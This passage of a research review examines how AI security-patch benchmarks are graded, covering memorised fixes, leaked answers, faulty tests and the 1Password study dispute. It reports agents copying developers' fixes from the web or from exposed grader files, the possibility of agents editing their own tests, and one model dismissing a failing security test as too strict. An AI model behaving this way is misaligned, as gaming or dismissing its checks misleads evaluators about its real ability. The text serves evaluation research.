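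The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, and about 40% were for the weakest combination. Each combination ran only once, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

The researchers sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake, and some fell under more than one heading:

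| Problem | Patches |
|---|---:|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a safeguard that was too weak | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Some of these mistakes are failures of security knowledge rather than of testing. A flaw in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, arose because the code used a length stated in the incoming data without checking it. Many agents wrote patches that stopped the PoC but still relied on that length, which an attacker can set to anything. This suggests that the agents did not understand which values were safe to rely on.

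Team Atlanta also asked an agent to choose among several patches that had all passed the automatic checks, giving it no reference patch or further test results. Choosing from three patches worked about as well as choosing from more, and on the full set of flaws the selected patches did at least as well as those from the best single agent in the group. Comparing patches may make a superficial one easier to recognise.

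### When a good patch fails the test

Stricter checks catch more bad patches, but they may also reject good ones that differ from the developers' own. Developers' tests often require the exact behavior of the official fix. Yu and colleagues show that tests for the image tool Exiv2 check the program's exit code and the full text of its error messages. A test for the Python interpreter accepts only one type of error. A patch that rejected the same input with a different message or error type would fail, even if it left no way to exploit the flaw.

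This problem is more serious when the required behaviour is undocumented. The PHP patch broke a published rule about mixed endpoints, so a failing grade was fair. A patch for the login lookup that used the message "Login failed" instead of the developers' "Invalid login" would be just as secure, and failing it would be unfair unless other software depended on the exact words.

A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. Le and colleagues describe a case in which an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and updated a test file. The developers had changed the same file, so the scoring software could not add their test and recorded a failure. The researchers now restore such files before they add the developers' tests.

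*PatchBench* accepts a wider range of fixes because it compares outputs only on harmless inputs. A patch can either reject an input that used to cause a crash or process it safely. AutoPatchBench compares values inside the program, and *PatchBench* argues that this can reject good patches, because two versions may calculate the same result by different steps.

Manual reviews have so far found little sign of correct patches being rejected. Differential testing in AutoPatchBench accepted all five patches that Meta's experts considered correct. *PatchBench* reports a manual review of the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and none of them properly fixed the vulnerability. These samples are small, though. Even if one rejection in ten were mistaken, a sample of 18 would contain no mistakes about 15% of the time.

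The same reviews found more mistakes in the other direction, where the checks accepted bad patches. Seven of the 12 patches that AutoPatchBench accepted in Meta's sample were wrong. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' tests and judged 74% equivalent to the developers' fix. Another 16% worked but were slower or less clear. The remaining 10% bypassed a safety check, for example by deleting an assertion (a line that stops the program when something has gone wrong). The available evidence suggests that the strict checks are still too lenient overall.

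The study by Yu and colleagues does not show how often developers' tests reject a sound alternative. They found a fault in each of the 1,250 patches that failed, but they treated the developers' solution as the standard. They also classed a patch as addressing the wrong cause if it changed a different function from the one the developers changed, which a valid alternative could do. Some of the failed patches might have satisfied another maintainer. Fifty-five had problems of coding practice. For example, one bypassed the existing error handling and made a later check redundant.

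Failing a developer's test is weaker evidence that a patch is insecure than a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) that still works. Le and colleagues recommend reporting the pass rates for developers' tests and PoCs separately and publishing the reason for each failure. Readers could then tell whether a patch left the program open to attack, broke a feature, or was never tested because the scoring software failed.

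## Remembered patches, leaked answers and faulty tests

A benchmark can have a sound rule for judging patches and still report the wrong score. Suppose the login lookup comes from a real product, and the test tries several attacks and also logs in as O'Reilly. A model may pass without working out the repair if it read the published fix during training, or if the testers left the fix in a file in its workspace. These problems raise the score, while others lower it by failing a good repair, either because the agent's commands stalled or because the test expects the developers' exact error message.

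### Measuring resemblance to the published fix

Outsiders can't check whether a company's training data included the published fix for an old vulnerability, so *PatchBench* looked for indirect evidence, namely patches that closely resemble the developers' own.

One of their examples comes from the image library OpenEXR. The developers' fix checks a boundary and prints error messages. Codex's patch adds the same check in the same place, with the same return value, but also adds a comment, words the messages slightly differently and changes a loop. The two patches would look quite different in a plain text comparison.

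The researchers therefore adapted CodeBLEU into a measure called DiffBLEU, which compares the edits and the code around them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DiffBLEU} =\; & 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r, \Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r, \Delta_c) \\
& + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}(C_r, C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}(C_r, C_c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ are the edits by the developers and by the model, and $C_r$ and $C_c$ are the relevant parts of the surrounding code. The four terms measure the same things as in CodeBLEU. However, the first two cover only the edits, and the last two cover the branches, loops and variable values in the code around them. Before the comparison, the software removes comments, replaces literal values such as message texts with placeholders, and labels each symbol as added or removed, so that adding a check does not match deleting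 one.

The researchers count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Matching the surrounding code adds at most 0.4, so a patch must also share much of the developers' wording.

To set the threshold, they had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 ARVO vulnerabilities, and three security researchers judged which patches were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. They then checked the threshold on a second sample of 100. The judges considered every patch above the threshold similar, along with 1.1% of those below it. If all 100 tasks produced a patch, 1.1% is one patch in roughly 90. That leaves only about ten above the threshold, which is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The judges were also assessing similarity, and could not tell whether Kimi had remembered anything.

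### Memory or one natural fix

*PatchBench* applied the measure to 300 tasks from SEC-bench in two settings. In the first, a model received the code the developers had changed, with the surrounding function or data structure, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the second, an agent using the same model had the whole repository, the PoC and the commands for building and testing. *PatchBench* later measured the same agents on its own benchmark, in which each flaw had been moved into a newer version of its project and the code around it rewritten.

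| Share of patches scoring above 0.75 | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, moved and rewritten flaws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex as the agent | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On SEC-bench the averages were about 11% for models alone and 25% for agents. The researchers suggest that an agent sees more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix.

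A simpler explanation for at least some of these matches is that many flaws have one natural fix. Two programmers working independently would repair the login lookup with nearly the same two lines. Many memory flaws need a single bounds check at a particular point, and fixes in ARVO are usually only a few lines long. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of how researchers judge whether patches are correct, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in syntax from the developers' own. They use the figure to argue against requiring an exact match, but it also implies that about three-quarters of the correct patches did match.

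If a bug has only one natural fix, that could also explain why the agents scored higher than the models alone. An agent can run the PoC and revise a patch that fails, so it probably produces more working patches. Working patches look more like the developers' patches than broken ones do. Comparing only the successful patches from each setting would help separate this effect from memory, but *PatchBench* does not report this comparison.

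The agents might also have read the fix during the test. Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench leaves the project's full history in the workspace, including the commit that fixed the flaw. *PatchBench* does not say whether this history was removed for the memorisation study. A model given only an excerpt of the code could not see this history.

*AgenticRepair* draws the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark, that its agents wrote new repairs. Its evidence is that none of its 298 patches exactly matched the developers' fix and that the average overlap in changed lines was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That conclusion doesn't follow either. Codex's OpenEXR patch was not an exact match, and a line-by-line comparison counts a line as different even if only one word has changed. The average can also be low when a minority of patches are close copies. If a tenth of the patches shared 90%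 of their lines with the developers' fix and the rest shared 3%, the average would still be about 0.12.

The near-zero rates on the moved and rewritten flaws don't prove that the models relied on memory, because these tasks are also harder. *PatchBench* chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. About 40% of the agents' patches scored exactly 0, which the researchers take to mean that they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. Such patches can't resemble the reference, so the rate would have fallen even if no model had remembered anything.

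A cleaner experiment would give a model the same flaw before and after the code is rewritten. *BenchChecker* (2026), an assessment of bug-fixing benchmarks, describes a similar study by Kong and colleagues. That study tested whether a model could still produce the original patch after heavy changes to the code in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on vulnerabilities from before and after its training data ends. *BenchChecker* notes that recent security benchmarks found only limited differences between the two groups, which is some evidence that memory adds little to the scores. However, a model could have seen the patch for a vulnerability that appears to be new. In CVE-Bench, 16 of the 20 vulnerabilities became public after March 2026, but Gatti Pinheiro warns that developers may have published a fix months before the CVE appeared.

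The clearest evidence that models have memorized benchmark tasks comes from general bug fixing. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could, for at least some tasks, reproduce the original human fix or recite details of the task description word for word. A model could arrive at an obvious fix without having seen it, but it couldn't recite a task description that way. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. Security benchmarks draw on the same sort of public code, but most are newer and less well known, so models have probably seen less of them.

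The 25% figure therefore measures close resemblance, and the share of remembered patches could be lower or higher. DiffBLEU would miss a patch if the model remembered the idea of the fix but wrote it differently. The figure also doesn't show how much memory raised the success rate, since an agent that remembered a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. Le and colleagues say that exact recall can't explain most of their results. A remembered copy of the developers' patch should pass the developers' tests, but about a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the PoC did not.

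### Answers left in the agent's reach

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up. Le and colleagues describe five incidents from runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including three in which the harness let the agent see the answer.

The first involved a compression package written in Go. The researchers had left web search on, the default setting. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, and the fourth retrieved the developers' fix. The agent later cited the page and reported that its patch followed the same approach. The patch passed both the PoC and the developers' test.

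Stricter tests would not have helped here, because a copy of the developers' fix is correct and passes every sensible test. The error lies in treating that pass as evidence of the agent's ability. Wu and colleagues distinguish contamination, where a model has already seen material from the benchmark, from overfitting, where a patch works only on the checks used to select it. More test inputs can expose overfitting, such as a patch that blocks only a single PoC.

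In another incident, the agent's workspace included the full history of a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug description, an earlier bug had returned. The agent looked up the earlier fix and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have done the same. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the score is meant to measure. Searching the history is a useful skill in a repair tool, but it spoils a test of whether the model itself knows how to fix the flaw.

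Such leaks are also hard to prevent by deleting only part of a repository's history. Epoch AI's tests block network access and delete all history from after the original bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. This hides the official fix, but it would not have helped with the web library, where the useful commit was an older one. Le and colleagues' standard harness deletes the whole history and leaves a single commit containing the flawed code.

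The third leak came from an early version of their harness, in which the agent had full administrator rights. The researchers had told it to look in a folder for build and test instructions. The same folder held the grader's files, including a configuration file that pointed to the developers' patch. On a PHP bug, the agent read that file and then made the same edits as the developers.

In all three incidents the agent used access that the testers had given it. The researchers deliberately recreated the conditions for the second and third, so these cases show that this can happen but don't show how often it does in published tests. Their survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets suggests that agents often have the opportunity. Six, including SEC-bench and ARVO, keep the full project history, and none blocks internet access at the network level. The survey covered how each benchmark was set up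 and did not establish that such access had raised any published score.

Closing these routes can also distort scores. Gatti Pinheiro gave the agents in CVE-Bench no general command line, partly to stop them searching project histories or the web for solutions. The two Laguna models tried to use one anyway, in 13 and 9 of their 60 runs, and sometimes spent several of their 20 turns on commands that could not work. They may have scored lower than they would have with their usual tools.

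### Faults that make an agent look worse

The other two incidents that Le and colleagues describe lowered scores. In one, agents took far longer than the projects' build and test times could explain. Claude Code tried to send each command to a smaller model for a safety check, but the researchers' setup had no connection to that model. Each check hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. At that rate, the checks added an hour to a run of 30 commands.

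The researchers found the problem only by reading the log of requests to the models, because the agent's transcript showed no sign of it. Anyone without that log would have concluded that the agent was too slow or not capable enough, especially on large projects, where it had to run more commands.

In the last incident, the Fiber case, the scoring software could not install the developers' test because the agent had edited the same test file. Such collisions were the most common of the five faults, occurring in about 32% of cases in a full run over the 112 bugs. The misconfigured permissions that exposed the grader's files were the least common, at about 5%. Some of the affected patches would have received the same verdict without the fault, so a 32% collision rate does not mean that the score was 32 points too low.

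The faults also affect some agents more than others. An agent that often writes tests for its own repairs will have more conflicts with the developers' tests, while one that often searches the project history will gain more from a leak. A fault in 5% of cases can therefore reverse the order of two agents with close scores. Le and colleagues also worry about companies that train new models on successful benchmark runs. Such training rewards copying when copied answers are recorded as successes, and it discourages the behaviour that produces good repairs when those repairs are recorded as failures.

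### Tests that reject valid repairs

A test can be faulty even when the harness runs it correctly. According to the revision notes on *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, five of CVE-Bench's security tests rejected valid repairs that differed from the developers' own. Gatti Pinheiro corrected the tests on 28 May 2026, and each model's success rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 runs. The corrected rates are 50% for GPT-5.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 nano, 43% for GPT-5.4 mini, 33% for Laguna XS.2 and 32% for Laguna M.1.

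The way the tests were written helps explain the error. Gatti Pinheiro had planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many fixes came with none, so Claude Sonnet wrote the tests instead, working from the advisory, the flawed code and the developers' fix. Gatti Pinheiro then checked that each test failed before that fix and passed after it. This check can't catch a test that is too narrow, because the developers' fix will always pass it.

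The correction left the order of the models unchanged, but Gatti Pinheiro now reports that the OpenAI models beat the Laguna models by a statistically significant margin. The evidence for this is weaker than the post suggests. The post uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that only one of the two models solved. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of these and Laguna M.1 solved 5, for which the post gives a p-value of 0.015. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.) The usual two-sided form of the test gives 0.029 for the same counts, so the published values appear to be one-sided.

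With a two-sided test, only two of the four published comparisons fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. Three OpenAI models and two Laguna models make six pairings, but the post leaves out the two with GPT-5.4 mini while describing the other four as every pairing between the two families. Each model's 60 runs cover the same 20 vulnerabilities three times, so they are not independent. The lead may well be real, but 20 vulnerabilities are too few to be sure.

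OpenAI found the same kind of fault on a larger scale in SWE-bench Verified. It audited about 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the full benchmark. The rate among the other tasks is probably lower, since tests that reject good solutions make repeated failures more likely. Even so, a model that solved every problem correctly would have had trouble getting a perfect score without knowing what the tests expected. Remembering the official solution would help with these tasks, so faulty tests can increase the advantage a model gets from contamination.

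Other tests are faulty regardless of the model. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which tests a set of repair agents on the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, left out seven of the 176 vulnerabilities that had both a PoC and ordinary tests, because the benchmark's tests for those seven did not compile against the flawed version of the project. This can happen when a test calls a function that exists only in the developers' fix. A different but equally good repair would then fail.

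*ExploreRepair* also dropped five of the 40 vulnerabilities in VulnLoc+, a C and C++ collection, because their PoC tests already passed on the unfixed code. An agent that changed nothing would have received credit for all five. These tests would raise an agent's score, while the overly strict tests for the other seven vulnerabilities would lower it, so an average over both kinds of task would hide both errors.

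A patch can interfere with its own grading. Wu and colleagues describe how Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from early repair systems, which predate language models. In the tests for PHP, the harness used the patched PHP interpreter to help decide whether the patch had passed, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also corrupt the test result. Current benchmarks that run a project's tests from the copy the agent has edited have a similar weakness. Le and colleagues note that an agent could change or delete those tests, on purpose or by accident.

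### What testers should publish

Many of these faults are easy to find with the right records. Le and colleagues ask testers to state where the source code came from, how they cleaned it, and what network access the agent had. The developers' patch and the hidden tests should stay outside the agent's container. Testers should also check the log of model requests for unexpected calls. If a test could not be installed, they should record that as a harness fault, separately from failed patches.

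Wu and colleagues want each verdict on a patch to come with a record of where the tests came from, whether the agent saw them or their results, what behaviour they cover, where the expected answers came from, which software versions and tests actually ran, and how reviewers settled disagreements. They would put uncertain cases in a separate category rather than force them into pass or fail. They would also report how many valid patches a new check rejects and how many bad ones it catches. The count of rejected valid patches would have revealed CVE-Bench's narrow tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it would save reviewers work.

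In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) gives companies choosing a repair tool four questions to ask: whether the score included the maintainers' tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what the prompt said about building and testing, and how the testers counted time-outs and harness errors.

Neither the four questions nor Le and colleagues' reporting checklist would reveal a remembered patch. A benchmark could at least list the date of each fix, which may be months before the CVE date, alongside each model's training cutoff. Readers could then see whether a model does worse on fixes made after its cutoff.

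## The dispute over the 1Password study

Testing models on vulnerabilities too recent to be in their training data can keep remembered patches out of the results. The password manager company 1Password did this in a study it published on 6 August 2026. It reported that only 26% of the patches written by two leading models were complete fixes with no harmful side effects. In September the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the study and reported that 86% of patches had blocked the exploit. The two figures are compatible because they measure different outcomes for different sets of patches.

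Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. 1Password advertises its security products on the same page as its research. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a partnership with OpenAI in which the firm's engineers use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The engineers proposed 64 code changes in the first week. The 1Password paper uses two patches from that project to illustrate the limits of AI-generated repairs.

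### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 attempts

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain flaws of their own), by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious vulnerabilities that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. One of them, nicknamed Copy Fail, let a user of a Linux computer gain privileges they should not have. Another let an attacker escape the sandbox that separates Chrome's web pages from the rest of the computer. The other four, in the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI, could let an attacker run code. The researchers included a vulnerability only if its official fix made substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths. Most repairs are much smaller, and the median repair in ARVO adds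 six lines.

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each worked in three ways: writing a patch in one shot, revising it with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style, completeness and accuracy. Some gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix. With 20 attempts at every combination, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 across both models and all the vulnerabilities. Each transcript was also checked for signs that the model had looked up the official fix. The researchers excluded the 400 flagged attempts and rated the other 6,080.

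The two models also graded the patches, using the official fix as the standard. Each patch received one grade from a fresh session of the model that had written it and one from the other model. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's own summary, gives these results:

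| Outcome | Share of rated patches |
|---|---:|
| Fixed the flaw with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failures were incomplete repairs. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (Yamashita, 2026), a Japanese news report on the study, puts the share that left the original flaw in place at 51.5% and the share that added a new one at 4.5%, so about 2% did both. The patches in the middle row fixed the flaw but caused other problems, such as rejecting valid input along with malicious input.

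More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were also fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. The Spring AI flaw let user input reach a component that evaluates it as code. A sound repair replaces that component with a restricted one, but both models often only neutralised selected characters in the input, which is the same mistake as stripping apostrophes from the name in the login lookup.

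The 26% figure is less precise than the large number of patches suggests. The patches are repeated attempts at only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password reports that success varied considerably among them. Each vulnerability counts for about a sixth of the average, so replacing one that the models never fixed with one they fixed 90% of the time would add about 15 points.

Some press coverage generalised too far from a narrow sample. CyberScoop mentioned that the vulnerabilities were complex, but summarised the finding as generative AI being more likely to leave or create a security hole than to close one. That is true of the average in this sample (53.9% against 46.1%), but six deliberately difficult cases can't support it as a general rule. Wheeler notes that news summaries often didn't mention that the vulnerabilities were complex. The title of Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't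 work with Keith Hoodlet*, doesn't mention it either. This podcast interview with one of the paper's authors appeared four weeks after Trail of Bits published its criticism.

### Errors in the grading

The harshest critic was Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). Much of the post's evidence comes from the later pages of the 1Password paper. The automated grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time, and the models graded their own and each other's work, so they could miss the same errors.

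The reference patch for Copy Fail was also faulty. It was the Linux developers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next commit. The graders did not have the correction. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those.

That error makes the models look better than they were. If the other 224 patches had counted as adding a new flaw, the share of all patches in the study that added one would have risen from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had passed all 224 as clean, correcting those grades would lower the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 22%. Ottenheimer describes a similar problem with the Chrome flaw. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach had moved the vulnerability to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

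The 65.9% agreement rate is harder to interpret. Ottenheimer treats every mismatch as an error by the model, but Shi and colleagues found that people disagree about patches too. The paper's scale had five grades, so some mismatches could be about whether a side effect was serious enough to matter, and others about whether the vulnerability was still there. Without a count of each kind, nobody can tell whether the remaining errors raised or lowered the 26% figure.

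Ottenheimer accuses 1Password of disinformation because the researchers knew of these problems and still put the uncorrected figure in the abstract. They disclosed the problems in the paper, which is evidence against an intent to deceive. But Ottenheimer is right that someone who read only the abstract or the company's post would not have learned how unreliable the grades were.

### Wrong instructions and default settings

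Trail of Bits published its review, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September. According to Wheeler's summary, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, that some forbade testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings.

The study deliberately included wrong instructions, and real bug reports do sometimes misidentify a cause. The problem is that the published average depends on how many of the nine prompts were misleading. 1Password reports that 31% of patches were clean when the prompt contained only correct, carefully checked information, and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. With a different mix of prompts, the same models could have averaged anywhere between those figures. But even 31% is only 5 points above the published average, so by 1Password's count misleading prompts don't explain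 most of the failures.

The ban on testing may have mattered more. In PATCHEVAL, one agent's repairs more than doubled when Wei and colleagues gave it test feedback and more attempts. Developers sometimes have to work on code they can't run, but a result from those conditions is a poor guide to what the same agent could do if it could run tests.

There is less evidence about reasoning settings. ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, their defaults. A higher setting might have helped, though in *PatchBench* a fivefold increase in the spending limit raised Codex's success rate by only about two points. 1Password put the average cost of an attempt, including automated validation, at $2.11 for ChatGPT and $2.81 for Claude, so cost alone would not have prevented testing a higher setting on at least a sample of tasks.

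### The missing literature

In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticised the 1Password study's scholarship. The study says there is "very little prior work" in its area and cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. It omits Meta's AutoPatchBench, which had been public for more than a year. Meta had credited earlier work at Google, including a system that fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's collection and a benchmark of 178 bugs in several programming languages.

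Hussain also found arithmetic mistakes, a diagram missing the asterisks its caption describes, and comments from three people in the industry labeled "peer review". Hussain has worked at Trail of Bits and points out that the paper's authors all came to 1Password from there.

None of this changes how many patches worked. Hussain acknowledges this, arguing that a critic can show a claim is unsound without producing the correct figure. But omitting AutoPatchBench probably did affect the study's quality. Meta had already compared patched programs with the developers' versions on many inputs, a check that doesn't rely on a model to judge its own work. This check might have caught some of the patches that changed the program's behaviour, though it would not have caught the error in the Copy Fail reference patch, because comparing patches with a faulty reference gives faulty results.

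### How 26% and 86% fit together

Trail of Bits counted a patch as successful if it blocked the exploit supplied with the task. According to Wheeler, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) did so, after Trail of Bits excluded cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits warned that this figure greatly overstates how often the agent repaired the vulnerability.

The 3,067 patches are also about half as many as the 6,080 that 1Password rated. 1Password's own check for copied fixes removed 400 attempts, so a similar exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Wheeler does not explain how Trail of Bits got the smaller number. If it left out patches written under the worst conditions, for instance, the rest would do better by any measure.

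The figures would be compatible even if both came from the same patches. Suppose that 85.9% of 1Password's patches had blocked the supplied exploit (the unrounded figure), that its grades were right, and that every complete fix stopped the exploit. The patches would then divide like this:

| Type of patch | Share | Blocks the supplied exploit? | Clean fix? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw with no harmful side effects | 26.0% | Yes | Yes |
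| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes behaviour | 20.1% | Yes | No |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.4% | Yes | No |
| Blocks the exploit but leaves the flaw open | 37.4% | Yes | No |
| Does not block the exploit | 14.1% | No | No |

The first four rows add up to Trail of Bits' figure, and the first row alone is 1Password's. The 37.4% follows from the assumptions, and nobody has measured it. That share is large but not implausible. In *PatchBench*, which also selected difficult flaws, agents stopped the original PoC nearly twice as often as they solved the task, even though the prompts did not recommend wrong fixes.

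The choice between the two figures matters most to a team deciding how to review patches. Going by the 86% figure, rerunning the exploit would weed out relatively few patches, and people would have to find the clean fixes among the rest. The 1Password researchers argue, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that people who can judge such a patch often understand the flaw well enough to have written a good one themselves. That worry is reasonable for vulnerabilities like these six, but a reviewer can check a two-line repair to the login lookup in a few seconds.

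### What 1Password revised

1Password updated the study on 26 October. The paper's new title, as Yamashita gives it, includes the words "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", a qualification that many headlines had dropped. The revised post gives the 31% and 15% figures near the top and describes the 26% as an average over prompts "of mixed correctness". 1Password accepts that the constraints it chose may have limited what the agents could produce, but defends them as plausible conditions for a developer. It says the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, took no part in the update.

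The revised post keeps the 26.0% figure and omits the 65.9% agreement rate and the faulty Copy Fail reference. Its account of the original hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the August paper. According to the post, the team expected more than 67% of patches to be clean fixes, but in the paper Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The results confirm the prediction in the paper and contradict the one in the post.

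1Password has published all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, along with the software that generated and graded them. Other researchers can regrade the patches with better tests or leave out the prompts they consider unfair.

### Repair under bad guidance

The study's most useful evidence concerns what happens when the person asking for a repair is wrong. All the published comparisons point the same way, but the size of the effect varies a great deal:

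| Source | Better guidance | Worse guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password's revised post | Correct information: 31% | Wrong cause or fix: 15% |
| Yamashita, on the revised paper | No suggested fix: 24.7% | Plausible but wrong fix: 7.4% |
| Ottenheimer, on the August paper | Correct guidance: 65.0% | Wrong guidance about the cause: 15.2% |

The first two rows count clean fixes. The third gives what Ottenheimer calls a "fix rate", which may include repairs that changed the program's behaviour. Alternatively, the comparison may cover different prompts. The difference matters because a 65% success rate with correct guidance would make a model a much better repair tool than a 31% rate would.

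The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Ottenheimer rejects the headline figure but accepts that bad guidance did real damage. Grading errors that affected both groups equally would normally make the gap between them look smaller rather than create one. But the errors may have been unequal, because a patch that follows a wrong suggestion looks less like the official fix, and a grader using that fix as its standard might have been more likely to reject it.

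Suggesting the wrong fix also seems to do more harm than suggesting the wrong location. When Wei and colleagues pointed models to the wrong lines, the number of repairs fell by less than a tenth. A model that reads the surrounding code can discover that the flaw is elsewhere, but a model given a plausible wrong fix can carry it out without looking further. Asked to repair the login lookup by removing apostrophes from names, a model might do so, even if it would have written a parameterised query without the suggestion.

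Yamashita reports that some of the agents sometimes used their tools to gather information that contradicted the advice in the prompt, then followed the advice anyway. The researchers think that automated settings may strengthen this tendency to go along with the user. Such a failure is weak evidence that the model didn't know the right repair, since the model might have made that repair if nobody had suggested a different one.

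The study can't show whether people would have done better than the models. Mierczuk and colleagues believed that developers would have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance, but, as Ottenheimer points out, they did not test any developers. Ottenheimer offers two faulty human fixes as a comparison, the first fix for Copy Fail and a fix for the web server freenginx, but two examples are too few to estimate a success rate. The official fixes can't be used to estimate one either, because the study treats them as correct by definition. A fair comparison would give the same misleading prompts to developers who had not seen the official fix.

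## Whether models use their security knowledge when not asked

Even the misleading prompts in the 1Password study stated that the code contained a vulnerability, which most programming requests don't do. If a developer asks for a "remember me" box on a login page, a model can add it without mentioning the joined-string query a few lines above. It might also write a second query in the same style to look up returning visitors.

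Such a failure has two broad explanations. The model may not know that joined strings are dangerous, or may not know how to write the safe form in this setting. Or it may know both and not use that knowledge while carrying out the stated task. The first problem requires better training, but a reminder or a separate review might be enough to fix the second.

### Insecure code from ordinary requests

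Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often agents write secure code when nobody mentions security. From each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, they made three tasks by removing the affected functions, the affected files or a large part of the project's source code, for 450 tasks in total. The agent received a description of what the missing code should do. Hidden tests checked whether its replacement worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

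Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working and secure code for 24.7%, although it had solved 59.2% of the repair tasks in *PatchBench*. The two scores are based on different vulnerabilities, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured large projects and fixes that touched many lines, so the difference doesn't measure how much skill a model loses when it moves from repair to ordinary coding. But a good repair score doesn't guarantee that a model will write secure new code.

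Agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. They almost never prevented a program from revealing data it should withhold (0.7%) or from fetching addresses it should refuse (2.4%). The researchers suggest that a careful programmer writes a bounds check without being asked, while the rarely secured cases depend on an unwritten policy. In some of those cases, the agent may have lacked a requirement, such as which addresses a particular company wants to block, more than it lacked security knowledge.

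Security experts also read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model, and found signs of both explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left large gaps in basic defences, which looks like ignorance. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the written requirements as complete. When its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict and left the code unchanged, which is hard to attribute to ignorance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

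*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in older models. Its benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 feature requests for Python projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Agent wrote working code for 57.0% of the requests, but working and secure code for only 11.8%. One request, from the web framework Django, asked for a function that checks a password. The agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, and that difference in timing can reveal which usernames exist. Django's own version does extra work in that case so that every check takes about the same time. Human programmers originally wrote all 186 features insecurely, so the results don't show that models are worse than people.

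### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

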